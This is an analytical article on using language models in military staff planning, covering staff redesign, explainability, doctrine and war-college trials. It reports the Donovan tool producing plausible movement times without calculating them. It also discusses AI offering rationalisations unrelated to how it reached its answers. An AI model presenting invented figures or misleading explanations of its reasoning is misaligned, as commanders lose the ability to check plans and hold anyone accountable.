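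Speed is an advantage. If a machine draft saved nine of the staff's ten hours, the brigades would have nine more hours to prepare for the crossing, although the bridging column would drive no faster. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, makes an extreme version of the argument from speed. He expects AI to control the decisive early engagements of future wars entirely, and says that any force that keeps humans in or even on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035. Accepting that premise already means accepting that machines will plan as well as officers. His present-day evidence is mostly about how fast AI helps forces find and strike targets, a much narrower job than planning a campaign.

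Sparrow and Henschke are more cautious about machine generals. They write that simulations do not yet represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough for an AI to learn command by playing wargames against itself. They also call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs "undoubtedly overdrawn", because the label depends on who is counted as part of the team. For example, if software sets every convoy's departure time and the drivers obey, the drivers are part of a minotaur, but the logistics officer who gave the software its priorities, and can change them, is still leading a centaur.

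### Smaller staffs that supervise agents

In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that military staffs have grown so large that coordination itself slows them down. Staffs are still divided as they were in Napoleon's time, they say, but have grown as armies added new functions and more data. A large headquarters is also easy to find and hit. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as an example of what happens to headquarters that stay in one place. If AI agents can combine intelligence and draft options, a few officers supervising them could plan faster and be harder to find. Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the old staff structure should be replaced, and they sketch three alternatives.

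In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few officers and gains its own agent. For the river crossing, the intelligence agent would work out what the enemy might do and pass this to the artillery agent, which would check possible targets against ammunition stocks. Officers would review the results. The design fails if the links between agents break. In the Relational Staff, teams of agents each produce a complete plan within seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses among them. One team might plan the northern crossing while another plans the southern. This design depends on the commander knowing enough to ask the right questions. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers works through a planning agent, while other agents keep correcting the plan for readiness, supply and enemy movements.

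Jensen and Strohmeyer report that language models gave the Adaptive Staff the highest score in every scenario. The team loaded more than 200 texts into Donovan, Scale AI's platform, and gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models had to interpret three sociologists, turn each one's theory into a staff design, list the design's strengths and weaknesses, and judge how it would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing. Groups of about ten officers then discussed the output in three workshops.

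So no real staff planned anything in this procedure, and the report's finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large ones is an opinion about hypothetical headquarters. Agreement among three models adds little when all three worked from the same texts and had helped to draw up the designs they were judging. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", but Jensen's article for Defense One makes the procedure sound like a trial by saying that the team tested the Adaptive Staff and that it outperformed the alternatives in each case.

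The study also had interested parties behind it. On CSIS's page for *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the page lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI. These ties don't make the idea wrong, and the report's main recommendation is sensible. It calls for several years of wargames that pit staff designs against each other, with annual reports to Congress.

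The argument about survival doesn't depend on the models' scores, because a headquarters of twelve is harder to find than one of sixty. But Jensen and Strohmeyer also want the remaining officers to take over when the network degrades, and this is where a small staff is weakest. In ten hours, sixty officers have 600 working hours to spend on a plan, while twelve have only 120 and lose their AI agents when the enemy starts jamming. The few who remain also become targets. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to try to blackmail or assassinate the switchers of a Relational Staff.

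They also concede, in a single sentence, that if the value of planning lies in the work and not in the finished plan, agents put that value at risk. Wilcox and Metcalf add a technical objection: in War College experiments, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about maps or remember a long exercise, so an agent that chains such steps together is a poor basis for reorganising a staff. However, they tested 2025 systems and admit that the technology has already moved on. Even Scale AI, which sells these systems, writes in *Agentic Warfare* that "AI is unreliable without humans".

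In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose a more careful cut in staff, based partly on a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software drafted options much faster than people did. They would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, especially by combining intelligence and maintaining running estimates, and would largely preserve the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it. They warn that a headquarters relies on redundancy among its people to survive a severed link or the loss of a section chief in a crisis.

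The same officer often maintains an estimate and coordinates with other staff. A logistics officer who has maintained the fuel estimate all week is the one most likely to notice that the fuel trucks and the bridging column need the same road. If a machine maintains the estimate, she may come to the coordination meeting knowing less, or she may know more because she spent the time she saved talking to the engineers. Nobody can tell which by reasoning alone, so Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to turn one headquarters into a testbed. The trial would be most useful if it included the two shocks they warn about.

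### Advice that nobody can explain

Jensen and Strohmeyer's supervisors are supposed to understand what their agents recommend. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, doubt that they always can. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the Army War College and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They open with the American Civil War campaign against Vicksburg in 1863, when General Grant cut loose from his own supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate Sherman thought he was walking into a trap, but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair think AI will put commanders in Sherman's position. Their argument has three premises:

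1. Advanced AI will make strategic judgements that are far better than human ones in some complex domains.
2. The more creative such a judgement is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand.
3. An explanation won't close the gap in time, because the AI may supply a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

A commander who rejects whatever she can't understand may therefore lose to an enemy who doesn't. Hill and Blair support the first two premises with evidence from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a mistake but that proved pivotal. In an earlier essay, Gerras and Hill had argued that AI would make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders.

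Hill and Blair want several independently built AI systems to work on the same problem, so that commanders don't have to trust one machine blindly. If the systems' answers agree, the plan goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate why. This resembles the practice of artillery units, which compare firing data that two people have calculated separately and fire only if the results match closely enough.

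This remedy is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Three systems are unlikely to independently reach a plan as strange as Grant's, so the check would tend to discard brilliant plans along with bad ones. Instead, when one system proposes a strange plan, the others could judge it. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make different mistakes.

Suppose experienced officers think 100 machine plans are reckless, but 10 of them are good. Three systems check each plan, and each approves a good plan 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will approve about 5 of the good plans (10 × 0.8³) and fewer than 1 of the bad ones (90 × 0.2³), so about 88 per cent of the plans that pass will be good. If the systems always make the same errors, they will approve 8 good plans and 18 bad ones, and only 31 per cent of the plans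 that pass will be good. These numbers are invented, but models trained on much of the same text could easily be closer to the second case.

Artillery also has an advantage over planning, because a firing solution has a right answer and an observer sees where the shell lands. Go is similar, since the program had learned from a vast number of games that each had a winner. No AI has a comparable record of finished wars to learn from. Hill and Blair themselves point out that Sherman knew and trusted Grant.

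Their third premise conflates the computation that produced a plan with the reasons the plan should work. A commander might want both explained. She may well be unable to understand the computation, but she can still examine what the plan assumes about the enemy, what it needs, and what would show that it is failing. Grant's plan assumed that his army could manage without protected supply lines, and a staff could have debated that assumption. A staff can examine a machine's plan in the same way, and the machine's inner workings matter no more than Grant's did.

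Subordinates need the second kind of explanation too. When the bridging equipment arrives two hours late, a brigade commander must know the purpose of the crossing to change the plan sensibly. If nobody in the headquarters can explain the order, he has no basis for changing it. Hill and Blair's argument is therefore most plausible for a quick decision that nobody will have to adapt, and weakest for an order that hundreds of officers must carry out using their own judgment.

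### Does command need a kind of reasoning that AI lacks?

Defenders of the human role who want to show that machines can't command at all usually appeal to abduction, or inference to an explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it as reasoning that starts from a surprising fact C, notes that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect A. Induction, by contrast, generalises from past cases.

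Suppose the enemy pulls his guns back from the northern bank of a river. If such withdrawals have usually meant a retreat, an officer reasoning inductively will predict one. An officer reasoning abductively asks what would explain this withdrawal, and may think of something she has never seen before, such as a plan to open a dam upstream and flood the bank. She then sends someone to look at the dam. Wilcox and Metcalf quote Wellington, who said that the business of war was "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". They call this deduction, but it looks much more like abduction.

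Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that war demands abductive decisions, while machine learning, which they also call "narrow AI", relies on induction. Because neither kind of logic can replace the other, they conclude that AI will remain of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, even with more data and computing power. The journal received their first version on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Wilcox and Metcalf apply the argument to generative AI, whose algorithms, they write, inhibit novel recommendations "by design".

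If the second premise is about how these systems learn, it is largely right, since training fits a language model to text that people have already written. But how a system learned doesn't settle what it can do afterwards. Natural selection also worked only on past results, and it produced brains that can explain new events. The training text includes many examples of abductive reasoning, in medical diagnoses, accident reports and detective stories, and a model that continues such text well has to produce explanations that fit the evidence.

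Hunter and Bowen's second, more mathematical reason is undecidability, which they name in their notes as the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can imitate any computer, so no general procedure can always work out who will win. War is presumably no simpler, but a staff following the seven planning steps can't solve an undecidable problem either. Neither commanders nor the machines that advise them need a method that is right in every possible case.

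The remaining evidence is observed behaviour, for which Wilcox and Metcalf mainly offer an exercise where the model never raised Taiwan, although the students hadn't either. A single omission doesn't show that a model can't do something, and results on unfamiliar tasks changed quickly in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve the environments, but leading models scored below 1 per cent. Newer models did much better within months.

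The scores at release would have supported Hunter and Bowen. The later improvement counts against any claim that such systems can never handle a situation with unfamiliar rules. A player who doesn't know the rules has to guess at an explanation, test it and revise it, which is at least very close to abduction. The scores don't show how a model does this internally.

The scores are much weaker evidence of an ability to command. The environments are small and respond consistently to what the player does, so a wrong guess wastes only a few moves. A river crossing happens once, and the enemy may have moved his guns to suggest a false explanation. An officer who tests her guess by sending a company across may lose the company. A better test for planners would use new scenarios with planted deception, in which officers and models separately explain what is going on and what they would check next.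 Until someone runs such a test, AI's ability to command is unproven. That does not make it impossible, and the next model could demonstrate it.

### Judgement and responsibility

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that the main challenge is whether relying on AI changes how commanders develop and use judgement, even if the machine sometimes makes better recommendations. They start from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. This ability is partly a gift, but officers develop it by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty, and they lose that practice if a machine decides for them. They also argue that because war serves political aims, somebody must be able to answer for how it is fought.

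Brittain-Hale and Soldaat name three ways AI wears down this ability. The first is automation bias. The second is "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone uses similar models and so misses the same surprises. This would also defeat Hill and Blair's cross-checks. The third is "delegated infopolitik", in which software contains political and ethical choices that the commander never made and can't see.

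If machines plan better, the argument that officers need practice is much weaker during an operation. Suppose the staff's own plan for the crossing would lead to 40 casualties and the machine's would lead to 25. A commander who chose the staff's plan to keep her officers in practice would be accepting 15 more casualties for that practice. Her officers should get it in training instead, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's remedies tend towards this. They want military academies to have officers write down their reasoning, challenge each other's conclusions and keep a way of working without the machine. Even Lacey, who expects AI to run the decisive battles, thinks officers will have to understand war as deeply as they can.

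The question of who is responsible depends less on how good the plan is. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold some human further up the chain of command answerable for what a machine decides. The bereaved would then have someone to hold responsible, but that person might have had no real part in the decision. Sparrow and Henschke also observe that soldiers already obey superiors who don't justify themselves, so orders from a machine may not be as different as they feel. They still differ, because a court or a parliament can question a general, learn why he gave an order and punish him.

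The worry about hidden choices still applies in full, because a plan can only be better by some standard. In the decision matrix for the river crossing, swapping the weights on speed and protection changed which site scored highest. A machine might find the best plan for either set of weights more reliably than any officer, but it can't settle how many soldiers it is worth losing to cross earlier. If a contractor fixed the weights two years ago, nobody in the headquarters has made that decision.

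Hill and Gerras ask whether an AI programmed to prioritise low human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader assisted by AI. Perhaps it could, but people would have chosen that priority when they programmed it. Choosing well requires knowing how an hour's delay or a thinner defence affects a battalion on a river bank, and officers have so far learned this by arraying the forces and fighting the wargame themselves.

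## What doctrine and policy say about who decides

An American officer who releases an order that a language model drafted must obey the law of war and the Pentagon's directives. Army doctrine is also authoritative, but the Army expects officers to apply it with judgement, so a staff that is short of time may shorten the planning method. Articles by serving officers are only advice, even when they quote doctrine.

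Writers on military centaurs rely on two distinctions from Army doctrine: the commander drives planning while the staff supports it, and command is an art while control is a science. The Army publications that contain these distinctions date from July 2019, when they replaced editions from 2012. ChatGPT appeared more than three years later, so the Army did not have generative AI in mind when it made either distinction.

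### The commander's share of planning

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division, use the first distinction to decide where AI belongs in a command post. In an article for the Modern War Institute, they summarise doctrine as "commander driven and staff supported". The commander frames the problem, chooses the approach and accepts risk, while the staff keeps estimates, compares options and turns guidance into orders. The captains write that AI's role should follow this split exactly, with AI helping the staff do its work.

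In *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process*, the Army describes planning as a range from conceptual to detailed. The commander personally leads conceptual planning, which means understanding the situation, setting objectives and putting the operation in a broad sequence. The commander leaves most of the detailed planning to the staff, who handle matters such as movement tables, fuel consumption and target lists. For a river crossing, the commander might decide that the division has to be across before the enemy's reserve arrives, and the staff would then work out whether the bridging company can get it across in time.

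This divides work between two groups of people. The captains themselves added the idea of giving the staff's share to a machine, and their practice doesn't quite fit it, because they had their plans officer, a member of the staff, build the courses of action by hand. So they actually divided the staff's own work, separating devising a plan from writing it up. That division is sensible, but the commander's role alone doesn't justify it.

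Conceptual and detailed planning also depend on each other. ADP 5-0 warns that conceptual planning must respond to detailed constraints, such as a deployment schedule that changes the whole approach. If the bridge takes seven hours to build instead of four, the division may no longer be able to cross in darkness, and the commander needs a different approach. When a staff accepts a machine's four-hour estimate, it lets the machine shape the conceptual part of the plan, which the commander is supposed to own.

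Army doctrine gives another reason to keep the staff's knowledge intact. The Army wants commanders involved in planning partly because they learn about the situation from their staffs, which is hard if the staff has only edited a draft. Doctrine also has a shortened method for decisions during an operation, called the rapid decision-making and synchronisation process. Instead of comparing several courses of action, leaders use experience and intuition to develop one workable option within the existing order. The Army's fastest approved method therefore relies heavily on what officers already know, much of which they learn by planning slowly at other times.

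### Art, science and responsibility

The second distinction, between command and control, comes from the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). Command is the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. The Army considers it more art than science because it involves intangibles that call for judgement. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. The Army considers it more science than art because it relies on measuring and analyzing things such as how fast a column moves or how much fuel it burns.

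The Army softened the distinction between the art of command and the science of control in 2019, when it stopped defining them as formal terms. The difference is now one of degree, which makes it hard to assign the art to people and the science to machines. ADP 6-0 lists ethical and legal considerations, along with movement rates and weapons effects, among the factors that constrain units under control. It adds that control takes some art, since commanders must judge their subordinates' abilities and allow for friction, the small obstacles that make simple tasks hard in war. For example, a movement table might show a battalion crossing in two hours when its commander may know that the drivers have been awake for two days.

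Measurement can also mislead when people have reasons to distort it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, recalls how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Pentagon used the enemy body count to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and a later survey found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective. The "science" half therefore needs judgement as well. A model given inflated reports of enemy casualties could calculate correctly and still recommend attacking an enemy much stronger than reported. Gallitelli wants doctrine to change to account for AI while keeping human judgement indispensable.

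Doctrine is clearest about responsibility. Under U.S. Army doctrine, command belongs to an individual person, not a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to deputies, subordinate commanders and staff members, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do. Command comes with rank or assignment, and software has neither, so it can't command. A minotaur, a team in which AI directs humans, therefore can't formally exist in an Army headquarters, though it can exist in practice if a commander signs whatever the system recommends.

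ADP 6-0 goes further in one sentence, describing decision making as knowing whether, when and what to decide, and "finally, understanding the consequences". This is the best support in doctrine for Wilcox and Metcalf's demand that planners understand a plan better after using AI. By this description, a commander who can't say what happens if the bridging equipment arrives late hasn't finished making the decision. The paragraph in ADP 6-0 doesn't specify which consequences she has to understand, or how well.

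### Decisions that belong further down

The question of who decides also arises between headquarters. Under mission command, the Army's command philosophy, subordinates have wide discretion in acting on the commander's intent. The Army adopted it because no plan covers every possibility and the people closest to a fight often understand it best. Orders should therefore give subordinates a result to achieve and the reason for it, and let them decide much of how to achieve it.

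A language model makes it easy to write orders that leave subordinates little to decide. A staff that once had no time to specify every route and timing can now do so in minutes. If it sends a brigade forty pages, it has taken many small decisions away from the brigade commander, perhaps without noticing. ADP 5-0 favours short, simple plans because people can read and remember them, and the Army quotes General George Patton's view that an order should not exceed a page and a half of typing. Someone therefore has to cut the draft, and to do it well she must know which details the operation depends on.

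Allied writers see a similar risk. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article with a largely European perspective, quotes NATO's definition of mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution. It criticises the wording because readers may conclude that commanders delegate only execution, which even Russia's rigid system does. Subordinates need freedom to decide as well as to act. The article argues that commanders must be able to question or override an AI suggestion, and that decisions must remain understandable to the commander who answers for them and the subordinate who has to trust them. NATO has not made that a rule, but the article is right to include the subordinate, who may have to adapt the order.

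### How far doctrine has caught up with generative AI

Field Manual 5-0 sets out the Army's detailed planning method. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* describes it as a dedicated planning manual that took over planning material from an older manual on staff organisation. The brigade captains write that the manual "will eventually require a chapter" on staff work with AI. They say they kept AI away from the commander's intent, the acceptance of risk and the signing of orders because of the nature of command responsibility, and "not because of regulatory prohibition". Their restrictions were therefore a professional judgement, and another brigade could decide differently.

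The officers who write Army doctrine have begun to use AI themselves. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army's doctrine directorate at Fort Leavenworth trains all its writers in basic AI use and wants one expert in each division. Its director, Richard Creed, requires humans to check every line a model produces for accuracy. In one case, a model based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the person creating the test caught the mistake only because they knew the subject.

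Creed's condition is unusually specific about what the human must do, but it covers the writing of manuals and would not be enough for an operational plan. Every line of a crossing order can be accurate while the order as a whole commits the division's only reserve before the enemy has shown where he will counterattack. An officer checking line by line might never question the use of the reserve.

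### The weapons directive and its limits

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

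The directive doesn't specify what level is "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American government said this depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It said nobody has to steer the weapon by hand, but people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. This is a looser requirement than having a human in the loop, and the directive doesn't use that phrase to describe it.

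The directive governs weapon systems, so it does not cover an assistant that drafts plans. A model that writes a crossing order does not select targets or fire weapons, although a mistake in the order could kill more people than a malfunctioning gun. Targeting software is closer to the boundary. If Maven recommends a target and an officer selects it, a person has still made the selection. If software sent its choice straight to a weapon that fired without further approval, the software and weapon together would look much more like an autonomous weapon.

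The directive requires the weapons it covers to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements are useful for a gun that shoots down rockets. A chat assistant would easily meet them, because anyone can see what it has written and close the window, so extending the directive to planning software would do little to ensure that a planner understood her plan.

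Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 is mainly about speed. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to put terms permitting "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. These terms limit what a supplier can forbid, but they add no duty for the officer who uses the product. Nor does being lawful make a plan sound, since an order that sends a bridging column down the wrong road can be lawful.

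### British and NATO rules on understanding

Britain comes closer to requiring that somebody understand what an AI system produces. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems *and their outputs*, and requires designers to build in ways for them to get it. The principle covers office work as well as combat, so it applies to a planning assistant. JSP 936, a ministry directive on dependable AI from November 2024, turns the principles into requirements for the organisations that develop and use these systems.

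The ministry accepts that nobody can fully explain some machine-learning systems. In those cases it wants either the system or its outputs to be auditable enough to satisfy whoever is formally responsible. For a language model, the realistic choice is to audit the output, for instance by asking the engineers whether a bridging estimate is right.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, require AI applications themselves to be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree. They also require a human to be clearly responsible for how the applications are used. If a supplier provided excellent documentation and a record of every source the model consulted, the application might meet the first requirement even if the officer using it had read none of this. The British wording, however, would treat the officer's lack of understanding as a problem in itself.

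The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles fall between the two. Their traceability principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including how its makers developed it and how it operates. Like the British principle, it concerns people, but it covers their understanding of the technology, not of the course of action a commander will ask them about.

All three authorities qualify the duty with the word "appropriate". The vagueness is defensible because the same principles have to cover software that sorts leave requests and software that proposes where a division should fight, and no single standard would suit both. But it is harmless only if someone at a lower level defines "appropriate" for each use. For planning, that would mean stating what an officer must be able to explain before she releases an order written with the help of a model.

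### Deciding without understanding

Suppose the crossing fails and investigators want to know who decided on the northern site. They will find the officer's signature, and the system's records may show when she opened the draft and when she released it. But they can't tell from this whether she knew that the plan depended on a four-hour bridge or had ever considered the southern site, even though every rule requiring a human decision was apparently followed. If they ask her now, her answer may reflect what she has learned in the weeks since.

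The Army already checks understanding at a different point, during preparation. ADP 5-0's chapter on preparation states that the people who carry out an order must fully understand the plan before they start, and that confirmation briefs and rehearsals help them do so. In a confirmation brief, a subordinate explains the order back to the commander who gave it, so the commander can immediately hear whether the subordinate has misunderstood it.

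That arrangement assumes that the headquarters understands its own order, which was reasonable when officers wrote every order themselves. When a machine drafts the order, the person giving it may need the same test as the person receiving it. A rule could require the responsible planner to explain the plan to another officer without looking at the text. She would have to name its weakest assumption, the best option the staff rejected, and the event that would make her change course. A basic check would take only ten minutes, which the staff could spare even in a ten-hour planning period.

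Such a rule could fail too. A planner could ask the model for likely questions and memorise its answers, and a tired commander could approve the briefing without scrutiny. An examiner who knew the ground could catch some of this by changing a fact, such as moving the enemy's reserve ten kilometres closer, and asking the planner what she would do, since her answer would be much better evidence of understanding than her signature.

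## Observations from war-college and staff-college exercises

Most public accounts of officers planning with language models come from military colleges. Their students are experienced officers, the plans are only for practice, and instructors can interrupt to ask planners why they chose one site over another. Between 2023 and 2026, schools of the Marine Corps University, the Army War College and the Army's Command and General Staff College used language models in exercises. The instructors, and sometimes the students, wrote up what they saw.

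### When Marine planners turned to the tool

Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, describe an early trial at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The students had to plan how American forces across a region could deter an adversary without fighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI built an experimental model called Hermes and loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. The team taught the students how to question Hermes, kept track of what they asked and talked with them informally about their experience. Students asked about trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects, and about enemy doctrine, such as how a country uses its diesel submarines. Jensen and Tadross thought Hermes was outstanding on doctrine, but noted that language models tend to struggle with distances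 and counting.

The record of questions is good evidence of what planners wanted to know, but it does little to show that Hermes helped them refine their courses of action. Jensen and Tadross do not report how many students took part or how many answers were right or wrong, and they include no plan from a team working without Hermes. Tadross managed Scale AI's defence accounts at the time. The article presents the trial as a pilot, and after three years of new models it is mainly of historical interest.

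The Marine Corps' Command and Staff College ran a longer trial in the 2024–25 academic year. In four of that year's five planning exercises, a small number of students had a tool that could run different language models. Chapa and Cantu, one a faculty member and the other a graduate, drew on student surveys and the vendor's data about how often people used the tool.

The students used the tool most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu conclude that a language model's value is most obvious when planners are looking for new ideas. The students may also have used it early because mission analysis is when a staff has the most to read, or some may have tried it once and lost interest. Usage data can't separate these explanations or show whether the answers were any good.

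The few students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence improved their results, but they also call the group self-selecting, and selection alone could produce the same pattern. If six of ten students rate the tool 3 out of 10 during mission analysis and the other four rate it 8, the average is 5. If the six then stop using it, the average rises to 8, even though nobody's experience has improved.

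Officers were also more eager to use the tool outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he turned to it much more readily when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, the staffs were big enough for many students to work in their own fields, and those who did consult the tool often found its answers redundant. It is sensible to ask a language model for the basics of an unfamiliar job, but this means officers rely on the tool most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. For example, an engineer would notice if the tool estimated four hours for a bridge that takes seven, but an engineer is also the least likely to ask it for that estimate.

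Many students began with enthusiasm but became frustrated when they couldn't get useful work from the tool. They also tended to ask each other questions instead, so group discussion often displaced the AI. Chapa and Cantu treat this as a problem and want planning teams to reorganise so that they use the tool at set points. It could equally be a good sign, because an officer who answers a colleague's question has to explain her reasoning, and both of them then understand the plan better. But a group that only talks to itself can share a blind spot. The trial doesn't show which effect was stronger, because the college didn't compare the plans of teams that used the tool with those of teams that mostly talked.

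### Donovan's failures at the Army War College

In late May 2025 the Army War College tested Donovan, Scale AI's platform for military users, in a week-long secret-level game with staff officers from US Army North. According to the US Army War College's *Issue Papers*, this was the first classified wargame to focus on war plans at the level of a theatre army, the Army headquarters for a whole region. The college's partners were the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the Global Information Dominance Experiment, a Pentagon programme that also paid for Donovan licences.

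*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan failed at three things a planning staff needs. It could not compute, so when someone asked for a movement time, it produced a plausible figure without calculating it. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables even worse. It also lost track of earlier exchanges unless users deliberately managed its context.

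A language model can lose track of earlier information because it can use only the text that fits in its context window. Suppose a staff tells the tool on Monday that a road is closed. By Thursday, the conversation may have grown so long that the software has dropped Monday's message, and the tool may then route a supply column down the closed road. The staff can prevent this by keeping a list of decisions and re-entering it, but someone has to maintain the list.

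Wilcox and Pfaff don't say how many questions the players asked or how many answers were wrong, so their account gives no error rate. The account is still believable because Jensen and Tadross had noted the trouble with distances and counting two years earlier.

Scale AI did not fix the problems with Donovan, partly because the programme that bought the licences had no way to pay for further development. The tool that staffs have may therefore still have a fault long after it has been fixed in the best commercial models.

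The War College planned another game for spring 2026, this time for the Army's new Western Hemisphere Command. The game was meant to help set the Army's standards for judging generative AI. Its results do not appear to be public.

### An anchored team and a missing island

On 18 July 2025, students on the War College's Theater Army Staff Course played a game about US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had learned from earlier experiments to discourage the team from using AI at the very start. Wilcox and Metcalf write that when the organisers did allow it, still in an early phase, the players immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

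Donovan recommended a plan that looked valid but did not account for the available resources. The team built on it for about thirty minutes before the players realised they didn't have the resources to carry it out. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The half-hour spent on an unworkable plan looks like anchoring, while the player's remark is closer to automation bias, because the team had already found the flaw. A staff might prevent anchoring by sketching its own options before it opens the tool, but that wouldn't necessarily keep officers from trusting the tool when it contradicts the facts.

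The game can't show how much of this anchoring came from AI. Teams also anchor on plans that people propose, especially people who outrank them. If a colonel had opened the session with the same under-resourced plan, the players might have taken an hour to object. The college could test this by giving some teams a flawed first plan from Donovan and others the same plan from a senior officer, then timing how long each team takes to abandon it.

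An exercise on 1 July 2025 led Wilcox and Metcalf to a different worry. Students on the Army strategists' basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with Donovan available. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that students' proposals had stopped dealing with Taiwan since it faded from the news. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan had mentioned the island. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a failure of abductive reasoning, and they base that argument on much more than this exercise.

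The omission is still a practical reminder that a model working from a staff's own papers may reproduce their gaps, and that planners could mistake the lack of any warning for confirmation that nothing is missing. Wilcox and Metcalf write that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights if the model is limited, but they don't report testing this. A facilitator could give the model the same papers twenty times, ask which regional issues they leave out, and count how often Taiwan appears. Taiwan is among the best-known disputes in the region, so the model might well name it if asked directly.

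The same exercise gives mixed evidence of anchoring. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt its answer, though they might have proposed something milder still without it. But they shared its blind spot, which a study that measured only how closely their proposal matched Donovan's would have missed.

Wilcox had reasons to expect trouble. Two months earlier, he and Barry had published the Modern War Institute's *NeoCentaur*, which warned about suppressed novelty, and they were developing their own approach for wargames. This makes it more likely that he noticed, remembered and published the episodes that fitted his view, though it doesn't discredit what he saw. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential".

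### AI as the umpire

Adjudication in a wargame means deciding what happens when two plans clash. Several colleges have given language models part of this job, so a planner can now write a plan herself and then use the model to attack it.

The War College used a language model to help judge the outcome of Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield described the game in the college's online journal, War Room. The students did most of their planning by hand and submitted a written concept of five to ten pages with a map. Faculty loaded both sides' plans into the model, which looked for points where they clashed and recommended an outcome. For large battles, the faculty decided who had won, and the model then estimated losses for the major units.

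The faculty had to edit out hallucinations and adjust outcomes so that students faced the problems the instructors intended. They had begun with a government-provided version of the AI tool Ask Sage, but it kept freezing and losing information, so they moved to commercial models, often on instructors' own paid subscriptions. Spahr and his colleagues considered this a security risk because even an unclassified game can reveal how American officers think.

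In this first trial, the faculty deliberately gave the model no criteria for judging the plans. It used three of its own: the balance of risk and decisiveness; how well a plan combined land, sea, air and other forces; and how it used allies. These resemble what the college teaches, and the article suggests that future faculty could write the criteria themselves. They should, because if the model rewards bold plans, students will learn to write bold plans even if the college never decided to teach that.

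### The Leavenworth wargame of November 2025

The Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth produced the most enthusiastic account. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a game on 12 November 2025 in which 32 officers, in two staff groups of 16, planned for a joint force trying to reopen sea routes in the Pacific against a powerful enemy. They spent three days developing courses of action before the game began. Two instructors and four students wrote the article, and the students had helped build the tool.

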